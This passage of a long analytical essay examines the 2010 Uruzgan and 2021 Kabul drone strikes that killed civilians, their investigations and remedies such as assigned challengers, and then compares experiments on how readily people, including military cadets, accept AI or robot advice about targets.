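The commander at Khod knew nothing of this plan. He had heard more threatening radio traffic and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack. He believed the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but one helicopter pilot later estimated three hours. To reach him, staff in Kandahar usually had to send a chat message to the drone crew. The crew's pilot would then radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on his satellite phone.

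The commander says he told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to approve the attack. The day officer says he would have stopped it if he had known, and the surviving records end too early to settle the matter. The helicopters attacked at 8:46. One of McHale's investigators put the vehicles 15 kilometres from Khod by then, up from 5.5 when the gunship first found them. Holder gives a final distance of 21 kilometres.

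### McHale's findings and the reprimands

McHale blamed both the drone crew and the command posts. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* reports his judgment that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that the crew ignored or played down any information that the vehicles were not an attacking force. He found that the command posts failed to give the commander the evidence and analysis he needed. They also took 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, which they should have reported at once.

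McHale was gentler with the commander, who had shown "tactical patience" by waiting for hours but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He thought the commander had too much to do because the command posts gave him so little help. He concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement but violated the intent of a directive that General Stanley McChrystal, the American and NATO commander in Afghanistan, had issued in 2009 to reduce civilian casualties.

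McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. According to the Los Angeles Times, a letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career. He also ordered new training for command posts, with standard terms for use under stress.

McHale was conducting an Army investigation, so he could not recommend discipline for the Air Force drone crew. McChrystal therefore asked the Air Force to conduct its own investigation. In a June statement, the US Air Force (2010) quoted its chief of staff as saying that "mistakes were made", and noted that the drone had not fired. Its investigation later concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly. On that view, the pilot's job was to report where the vehicles were going, and the commander's was to decide what the movement meant. But the commander made that decision without the lead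 screener's assessment, which the crew had.

### Gregory's case against blaming the crew alone

A member of McHale's team counted 19 passages in the transcript where the crew seemed predisposed to confirm the target, and 13 where they altered the screeners' assessments to fit. The commanding officer of the crew's squadron argued in reply that the crew complained about the screeners only among themselves, and that this never affected what the pilot told the controller. He also said that the controller had been leaning towards a strike well before the crew were.

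Gregory thinks both sides had a point. The first reply is weak, since the pilot added "possible" to the reports of children and left out the lead screener's assessment. The second is much stronger, because the controller called the vehicles "bad" about 15 minutes before the Predator crew first saw them. At 5:12, three minutes after the crew saw them, he told both aircraft that the team needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them. On Gregory's account, the crew adopted an interpretation that others had already formed, and then strengthened it.

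He also explains why the crew attracted so much of the blame. The Los Angeles Times published the cockpit transcript in April 2011, before the Pentagon released the full file, and most critics have relied on it. The transcript records the crew's private conversation, including their swearing and their hopes for a strike. It includes the gunship crew and the controller only when they spoke on the radio, and it includes nothing that people at Kandahar or Bagram said to one another, so readers couldn't know whether the officers there were just as eager or just as doubtful. The full file shows how many other people could have prevented the strike, though it doesn't show that the crew behaved better than the transcript suggests.

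### Diffusion of responsibility and its rivals

There are few obvious cases of people keeping their doubts to themselves, though we would expect such silence if diffusion of responsibility explained the strike. The lead screener objected twice in writing. The lawyer at Kandahar advised against a strike, and Benton's own deputy told him that the commander at Khod was right to wait. The watchers also kept up their effort, unlike the partners in the Berlin experiments. The crew studied the vehicles so closely that they spent long stretches debating whether one was a Chevrolet or a Ford.

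The night officer at Kandahar is the most likely example of diffused responsibility. He had the video, the chat and a commander to advise, and he left the judgment to the men on the ground. But he was also new and poorly trained, with no senior officer awake beside him, and there is no sign that he privately doubted the target. The drone pilot may be another example. He wondered how the possible children would affect the rules for a strike, and said he was "not worried from our standpoint so much" because the decision belonged to the commander. He was right about the rules, so it is hard to separate a weakened sense of responsibility from an ordinary division of labour. Nobody can rule out diffusion without knowing what the same people would have done alone.

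The crew's expectation of an attack fits the record better than the idea that people left the work to one another, which should have weakened reports of weapons and reports of children about equally. The crew passed on the report of a weapon at once, added doubt to the reports of children and withheld the sign that the vehicles were leaving. They even treated missing evidence as suspicious: when they could not see rifles, the pilot suggested that the men had hidden them under their clothes. The crew of the USS Vincennes also misread an aircraft in 1988 while expecting an attack, but they had the correct altitude available. In Uruzgan, much of the picture was ambiguous, which left more room for expectation to influence how the crew interpreted it.

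Holder makes a related argument that the crew and the controller were looking for whatever the rules required for a legal strike, such as weapons, adult men and threatening movement, and so never seriously asked whether the passengers were civilians. The controller did ask the drone crew about weapons first. This explanation is difficult to tell apart from the expectation of an attack in a single case, and Holder acknowledges that he has no comparable records from other operations. Training in how expectations distort judgment would address the expectation of an attack, but the problem Holder describes calls for someone whose job is to look for evidence that the target is civilian.

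Poor communications explain the failure of Kandahar's plan better than they explain the crew's omissions, because the radio to the controller was working when the lead screener's message arrived. The pilot talked to the controller at 7:08 and again at 7:16. The system had no second route for the screener's message to reach Khod if the crew chose not to relay it.

The commander's lack of video probably mattered less than it seems. Benton had the video and still got the direction of travel wrong, and the Predator crew had the best copy and still took the passengers for fighters. A portable receiver might have helped the commander more by giving him the chat than by giving him the video. He had decided against bringing one, partly because he expected the Predator's analysts to see more on their large screens. The Predator crew did not know he had no receiver, so they did not realise how much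 he relied on what the pilot told him.

The lawyer's objection is some evidence that reading the chat would have made a difference, since he had the screeners' messages in front of him and opposed the strike. But he was in an office at Kandahar, with no reason to fear for his life, and the night officer had access to the same chat and did nothing. The controller had also heard a weakened version of the reports of children, and dismissed them as possible fighters. The lead screener's message might have carried more weight with the controller, because he had wondered whether the vehicles were avoiding contact and nobody told him that an analyst with a map thought so too.

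## The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after about eight hours of surveillance of one car. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported that nobody involved had raised a concern, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*. In Uruzgan, by contrast, a screener and a lawyer had both questioned the threat, but the commander on the ground never heard their doubts.

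The strike came two days before the deadline for the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. On 26 August, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, and intelligence suggested that ISIS-K, an affiliate of the Islamic State, was about to attack again. The strike targeted a car and killed the man in it, Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid group. According to CIVIC (2021), which campaigns for the protection of civilians in war, the strike also killed three of his children (the eldest aged 20), a cousin, and five other children aged two to seven.

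### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strike cell that decided whether to fire was in Qatar. Its commander had the final authority. In the 36 hours before the strike, the cell and leaders at the airport received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of them conflicting. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. The intelligence also seemed to point to a particular compound, and as many as six Reaper drones were watching it that morning when a white Corolla pulled up.

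General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), then head of U.S. Central Command, later went through the car's movements stop by stop. Khan's New York Times article *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023) drew on 66 partly redacted pages of the first military investigation. The table combines these accounts with what reporters learned about Ahmadi's day.

| Time | What the video showed | How the military read it | What was happening |
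|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men took a bag from a third at the compound | A visit to an ISIS-K site | Ahmadi was collecting his boss's laptop from the boss's home |
| 9:35 a.m. | Three men entered a building | Another stop by the suspects | They had arrived at the aid group's office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men loaded the trunk | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| During the day | The car made many stops | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | He was running errands and driving colleagues |
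| 4:51 p.m. | The car entered a walled courtyard and a man approached it | A staging site and an accomplice | He had come home to his family |

The bag seemed important because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. Analysts judged from one package's size and the "careful handling" it received that it held explosives. One official told investigators he had become convinced that the people there were part of the plot partly because someone shut the gate and someone ran in the courtyard.

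Said thought the mistake was connecting the intelligence to this house and this car, not the intelligence itself. Militants fired rockets at the airport the next day from a spot about 200 metres from the compound, and Times journalists identified the car they used as a white Toyota. The strike cell may have had the right neighbourhood and the right kind of car. But the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, so a match was weak evidence.

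### How weak evidence added up

Said's main explanation was *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in ways that support an existing belief. An analyst who already believes that a car belongs to a bomber is more likely to mistake a heavy jug for a bomb. Confirmation bias resembles automation bias, but in this case the first suggestion came from intelligence reports instead of software.

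McKenzie said that watching a target all day lets a team "build probabilities", and that the "cumulative force" of the evidence led to the strike. This works only if each piece of evidence distinguishes bombers from other drivers. Suppose the chance that this was the right Corolla started at 1 percent, and analysts then saw five suspicious acts. If a bomber were three times as likely as anyone else to do each of them, the odds would grow by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 and the chance would rise to about 71 percent. If a bomber were only 1.2 times as likely, the odds would grow by a factor of about 2.5 and the chance would rise to only about 2.5 percent. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the acts as independent.) Carrying jugs and giving colleagues a lift are surely closer to the second case.

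This also helps explain why eight hours of surveillance did not save Ahmadi. McKenzie stressed that it was "not a rushed strike", though he also said that the cell had no time to study the "pattern of life" around the target. If analysts read too much into every ordinary act, more video makes them more confident but no more accurate. They needed a fact that could prove them wrong, and one may have been available. The car stopped twice at the office of an American aid group, which the cell apparently did not recognize. Looking up the address might have helped more than several more hours of video.

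### Two minutes over the courtyard

Ahmadi's car entered the courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53. The cell had watched the car all day but had only about two minutes to see who was around it at its last stop. It reported two adult men, one in the car and one outside.

The cell tried to limit the harm by firing while the car was stationary and setting the missile to explode inside the vehicle. It expected the courtyard walls to protect people in the street, but none of this protected anyone inside the walls. Ahmadi's children were running out to greet him when the missile hit, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*.

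Said's team found that a child was visible on the strike cell's video two minutes before launch. Stars and Stripes reported that he told reporters the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be looking for one. He told the New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch, but he thought a viewer could easily have missed the children then too.

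He may be right, but he already knew that children had died when he reviewed the video, and outsiders could not check his judgment because the Pentagon said it had no plans to release more footage. A fairer test would show the clip to analysts who don't know what happened, and ask half to follow a suspected bomber and half to look for civilians. If only the second group spotted the child, the cell's mistake was assigning nobody to look for civilians. If neither group did, the cell needed a better view or more time.

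The teams operating the drones worked apart from the strike cell and could add context only through a secure chat. A typed message is easy to miss on a busy screen, and its sender can't tell whether anyone has read it. CIA analysts, who were watching the car through their own drone, saw children moments before impact. They were not with the strike cell either, and their warning did not reach it in time. A voice link would have been quicker, though perhaps still too slow for a warning that came seconds before the missile hit.

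Better communication would have done less to correct the misreading of the car. An unnamed defense official told the Associated Press that Said thought it might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. Said found no sign that the support teams had any doubts to pass on.

### What analysts reported afterwards

Several officials and members of the strike team learned within 20 minutes of the strike that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video, according to sworn statements that Khan obtained. After reviewing the footage frame by frame, analysts concluded two to three hours after the strike that it had killed three children. An officer reported this to the two top American commanders in Afghanistan.

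These analysts could stop and replay the video, which the cell could not do before firing. They were also checking whether civilians had been there, while the cell had been trying to determine whether the car was the bomber's.

Publicly, Central Command first said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. An update some hours later acknowledged that there might have been some but suggested that explosives in the car could have caused them. It did not mention the three children. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published evidence that Ahmadi had been carrying water. It concluded that a propane tank had most likely caused the large fireball it had taken as proof of a bomb. Confirmation bias apparently continued to affect the military's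 judgment after the strike, even though its own analysts had by then supplied evidence against its original belief.

### An honest mistake

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. His report is classified, but the Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it on one page. He found no violation of law and blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He called the strike an honest mistake and said that the people he questioned could all explain their decisions logically.

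He left any discipline to commanders. In December, Pentagon press secretary John Kirby announced that McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command had recommended none, and that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had accepted their advice. Kirby described a failure of process and said the case for holding individuals accountable was not strong enough. After Uruzgan, by contrast, McChrystal had reprimanded four officers.

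Critics objected to both the investigation and its outcome. *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* questions the choice of an Air Force general to investigate a drone strike, and argues that a court of inquiry, a military panel with several members, could have investigated the strike more openly. It also argues that Said's remark about having to look for the child suggests some evidence of negligence. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell whether he was right to rule out negligence.

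Punishing the analysts would probably have done little good. They already seem to have been watching closely, so fear of a reprimand would not have made them more attentive, and it might have made them slower to report possible civilian casualties. But if the process failed, the people responsible for it should answer for that. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone program, told The Intercept that investigators had made the same recommendations many times after similar incidents. The finding of an honest mistake doesn't explain why the military had not acted on those recommendations.

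### A person whose job is to disagree

Said's recommendations covered only urgent strikes in cities. He called for better information sharing, a review of how strike cells check for civilians, and steps to counter confirmation bias. The main step he proposed was a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to question how the others interpret what they see.

A challenger watching Ahmadi's car could have asked how many white Corollas were in Kabul, who worked at the building where it kept stopping, and what else people carry in jugs in a city with an unreliable water supply. According to one witness, new intelligence before the strike indicated the attack would come a day later. A challenger could have used that to argue for waiting, although the cell was worried about losing the car.

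Appointing a challenger counters diffusion of responsibility by making one person responsible for speaking up. It also makes objecting easier, because colleagues won't take it as disloyalty. The commander still decides, but can't later say that nobody raised another explanation.

Assigning a challenger also has drawbacks. Other analysts may question less because doubting is now someone else's job, as people in the Berlin experiments checked less when they had a partner. A commander who hears an objection to every strike may also start to treat objections as a formality. Recording the objections and later comparing them with what was really at the target would show whether the challenger was improving the review.

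The evidence for the remedy is limited. Said based it on his diagnosis of one strike and said only that it might help. In the Uruzgan case, the lawyer's objection seemed to change the plan at Kandahar, which suggests that a dissenter can sway the officers beside him. But the lawyer believed his own objection. After eight hours in the same room hearing the same reports, a challenger will probably think the car holds a bomb, and he may argue less well against a view he privately shares.

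One way around this is to ask an analyst who hasn't heard the theory to describe the video plainly. A description such as "Men are loading jugs into a car" would have helped the Kabul cell, though it would still have needed information from outside the video, such as a map of aid offices.

A red team would have been less useful in the last two minutes, when there was no time for debate. The cell needed someone whose only job was to look for civilians and who could stop the launch. One person could not do that well while also arguing about the contents of the trunk.

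### The civilian-harm programme

The changes that Austin approved in 2021 were mostly classified, so it is unclear whether strike cells were given challengers. In August 2022, the Pentagon announced a broader plan, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which included training against cognitive bias and measures to avoid misidentifying targets. Under the plan, the Pentagon put specialists in the major regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. Staff sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on proposed strikes, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*.

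In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine chose the first, and two rejected all three because they wanted no cuts. Central Command asked to keep its 16 specialists and warned that losing them would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Its leaders also wrote that the work had made their forces more precise. These commanders were experienced and had little reason to praise a programme Hegseth disliked, but they were giving their judgment and did not provide a count of mistakes prevented.

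Hegseth went further than the option most of them had chosen. By the time the United States attacked Iran in 2026, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had one left, though it had said it needed at least nine. The Pentagon explained that it would build the work directly into the combat commands, according to a Politico report relayed by the Czech site natoaktual.cz, but that is hard to reconcile with leaving one person at the command that ran the war.

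Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. According to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, a defense official called the Maven Smart System, which is Palantir software, a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Software could help with some of this work, and a program that flagged the aid group's office in Kabul would have been valuable. But if the same data are used to choose a target and to check for civilians nearby, an outdated entry can cause errors in both steps, and someone still has to press the objection with a commander who wants to fire.

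In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, about the size that nine commanders had accepted a year earlier. Regional commands could rebuild their teams, and the Center of Excellence would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. ProPublica reported in August that a partial revival could come soon. But ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reported that the United States was not due to send a delegation to a meeting in Belgium of the international group on civilian harm it had helped found. The Pentagon says it remains committed to its responsibilities in this area.

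Colby's proposal may not bring back the challengers, even if Hegseth accepts it. Colby's memo justified the 70 posts by the need to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay those harmed, all of which happen after a strike.

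## Experiments on AI advice about targets

In Uruzgan and Kabul, colleagues and intelligence reports led people to think a vehicle was hostile. Software can now make that suggestion instead. Five recent studies measured how readily people accept such advice from a machine, and their results seem to conflict. In one, most people changed their answer when a robot contradicted them. In another, military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from a machine than from a human officer.

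### Advice that nobody could check

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator who had to kill enemies and spare civilians. In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

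The researchers had programmed the robot to disagree in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right, so its opinions were worthless as advice. Participants didn't know this, though the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. They also never learned which of their answers were correct. The researchers ran the experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 American adults online.

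| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer in firing or withdrawing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell by 18 points for the students and 24 for the online adults, counting only the rounds in which the robot disagreed with them. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer.

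Whether it is a mistake to give way depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose a person is right with probability *a* and an independent adviser with probability *b*. When they disagree on a question with two possible answers, the chance that the adviser is right is

*b*(1 − *a*) / [*b*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *b*)].

When a student who is right 72 percent of the time disagrees with an adviser, the chance that the adviser is right is 28 percent if it is guessing, 50 percent if it is as accurate as the student, and 78 percent if it is right 90 percent of the time. The students should therefore have ignored this robot, but they would have been right to follow a much more accurate one.

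Participants had little chance of working out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have done so. Two independent observers who are each right 72 percent of the time will disagree in about 40 percent of rounds (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), or roughly five rounds out of 12. The robot disagreed in six. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Changing their answers was reasonable given their belief that the robot was better at the task, but that belief was mistaken. An analyst who knew her software's measured error rate would be in a much better position.

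The robot also affected how sure people felt. Students who kept their answer after a disagreement had initially averaged 66 out of 100 in confidence, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards, so they decided whether to fire or withdraw based on an answer they still doubted. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement carried no information. A commander who asks an analyst how sure she is may therefore hear a more confident answer only because the software agreed with her.

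Students responded in much the same way to a life-sized humanoid robot and to a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 68 to 69 percent of disagreements with robots that discussed their choices with them, and in 65 percent with a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. A plain label on a target analyst's screen could therefore influence the analyst nearly as much as a talking robot would.

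People were less likely to change their answer if they had first said "civilian" than if they had first said "enemy". The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. This tendency would give some protection against errors in a machine-made target list, since every wrong entry is advice to harm someone.

The experiment tested memory, and participants could not look at the symbol again once it had disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues say that it does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. The results are better evidence about people who cannot check a machine's output, such as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, than about an analyst who can replay an hour of video.

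One remedy the researchers propose is to make people think about a case before they see the machine's advice. But their participants had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Choosing first may have helped a little, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group that heard the robot first.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

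In the next two studies, participants could sometimes check the advice by looking at a picture. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to compare an aircraft's features, such as the shape of its tail, with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary.

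Participants began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after they answered, and they could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

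The "curve" in the title links people's background in AI to how often they changed their answer after advice from the algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot recognise both its uses and its limits. The researchers measured familiarity with AI (such as following news about it), factual knowledge, and experience of using it or of programming. They then estimated how often people at each level would change their answers:

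| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On the combined measure, the people most easily swayed were ordinary members of the public with about an average level of background.

The curve is less certain at the highest scores because few participants reached them. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so some other trait of knowledgeable people could explain why they changed their answers less.

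The curve also combines automation bias with good use of the adviser, as when someone replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The results for people who had done badly in practice are more useful. About half of the changes corrected a mistake among those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. People who know more about AI thus seem to choose better when to follow its advice, at least if they are poor at the task.

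Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. The skilled group also followed an algorithm still in testing less often than a tested one (16 percent against 20 percent), while the unskilled group followed both about equally often. Most participants were not skilled, with an average practice score of 2.65 out of five, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any adviser described as trained.

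### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, two of the same researchers and a third colleague gave this test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm. In those rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, so they could have caught a wrong recommendation by looking carefully.

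| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials only (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials. If the algorithm was wrong in about half of those trials, as the design implies, cadets followed about 8 percent of its wrong advice, close to the 8.3 percent that Kahn and colleagues estimated after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0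 to 21.3 percent for civilians, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The researchers report that algorithm aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups, with participants rejecting correct advice in 44 or 45 percent of all trials. If about half of the advice was correct, both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who mostly said in the same survey that they were interested in using AI.

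A more likely explanation is that the count includes people whose first answer was already right. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so someone who already agreed with the adviser could not be counted as following the advice. The number of trials supports this reading. The design would produce about 524 AI-advised trials, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The analysis includes 516, so it does not seem to have excluded trials in which the cadet and adviser agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

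The same way of counting probably also understates automation bias. In some trials, a person's first answer already matched the wrong advice, so they could not switch to it. Including these trials lowers the rate for both groups. The share of people who gave up a correct answer for a wrong one must be higher than 8.3 and 18.2 percent, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### Why the cadets did better

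Kahn and colleagues think the cadets may have had a lower error rate because West Point teaches every cadet about military decision-making and working with AI, though they say they cannot prove this. The cadets did know more about AI than the civilians, but in the researchers' statistical model, background in AI had no significant effect on following wrong advice. That result doesn't fit well with an explanation based on AI education, or with the curve from the larger survey.

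The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, which is about chance. A person who can identify an aircraft needs less help and can tell when the help is wrong. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets differed from the civilians in nationality and in having been selected by West Point.

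Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in testing, while the young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested equipment is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Officers who respond strongly to official assurances will do well only if those assurances are accurate. Patriot crews trusted their system, as the Army had told them to. The researchers similarly warn that standard procedures could lead personnel to trust AI more than it deserves, even if no individual operator is biased.

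### The same intelligence from a person or a machine

Researchers can also look for algorithm aversion by giving people similar advice from a human and from a machine and comparing their responses. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross did this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), using a close replica of a real system that recommends targets. Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, many more than in the other studies of military groups.

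*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap was largest when the strike was likely to cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

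According to the abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026) on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, the results contradict "widespread fears of automation bias". A comparison between two sources cannot support so strong a claim. If, to use invented numbers, reviewers approved 80 of every 100 wrong targets proposed by a human officer and 70 of every 100 proposed by a machine, they would trust the machine less than the officer but still approve most of its mistakes. To measure the automation bias that matters for the people near a target, researchers have to include wrong targets and count how often reviewers approve them.

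For the same reason, a lower approval rate for machine intelligence is not necessarily algorithm aversion. If the software makes more mistakes than intelligence officers do, or if nobody has told the reviewers how often it is wrong, holding back from a strike that could kill many civilians may be good judgment.

The effect of the extra detail can also be interpreted in two ways. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier on Security, the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each strike. These could have let them judge the target for themselves instead of relying on the software's recommendation, and the abstract says that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But details can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive, as the careful handling of a package did in Kabul. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that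 were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation is useful if it helps a reviewer reject wrong targets as well as approve right ones.

Another commenter wondered, given press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza, whether the personnel were more careful because they knew they were being studied. This is a reasonable concern about all of these experiments, but it matters most for one that found personnel were cautious.

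The other studies don't show a general preference for human advice. Across the full survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the algorithm more than the human. The West Point cadets treated human and AI advisers almost identically. Only the Israeli personnel clearly favoured human intelligence, perhaps because approving a strike with a stated civilian toll has higher stakes than identifying an aircraft in a survey.

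### Three months with the same adviser

In most of these experiments, people had only a few minutes to get used to an adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with one for three months during a course. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets in a simulated command centre.

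At the end, the cadets faced a moral dilemma about a war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about four million. After they chose, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share was nearly the same among those advised by the robot (48.8 percent) and by the human (47.6 percent), but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

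The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if it meant losing more soldiers. Of the 30 cadets who had already changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice. About a third of all cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one had.

Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet cadets with a robot adviser changed their choices as often as those with a human one. Asking analysts how much they trust their software may therefore be a poor way to measure how much it influences them. The robot's influence didn't last once the cadets heard the opposing case, which offers mild support for appointing someone to argue against a strike.

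The experiment had no group of cadets who reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether three months with an adviser makes people worse at noticing the adviser's mistakes about targets.

### Why the results conflict

The headline figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

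| Study | What people could check | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Nothing, because the symbol had gone | Changed answers after the robot disagreed | 58% and 67% |
| Horowitz and Kahn | The aircraft, partly hidden | Changed answers after any AI advice | 16% to 25%, depending on background in AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | The aircraft, with enough visible to identify it | Wrong AI advice followed, out of all wrong AI advice | 8% of cadets' trials and 18% of civilians' |
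| *Black Box Warfare* | A strike scenario, with more detail in one version | Willingness to approve a strike | Lower for machine than human intelligence, until people got more detail |
| Tossell and colleagues | Nothing, because the dilemma had no right answer | Changed choices after advice | 48% |

The results of the robot experiment and the nine-country survey are closer than they look. The robot experiment counted changes only when the adviser disagreed with the participant, while the survey also included rounds in which they already agreed. Because the survey's advice was randomly right half the time, it would have contradicted people in about half of the rounds. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, the survey's range of 16 to 25 percent corresponds to about 32 to 50 percent of disagreements. This is still lower than the rate in the robot experiment,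 but the difference is smaller than the roughly threefold one in the unadjusted figures.

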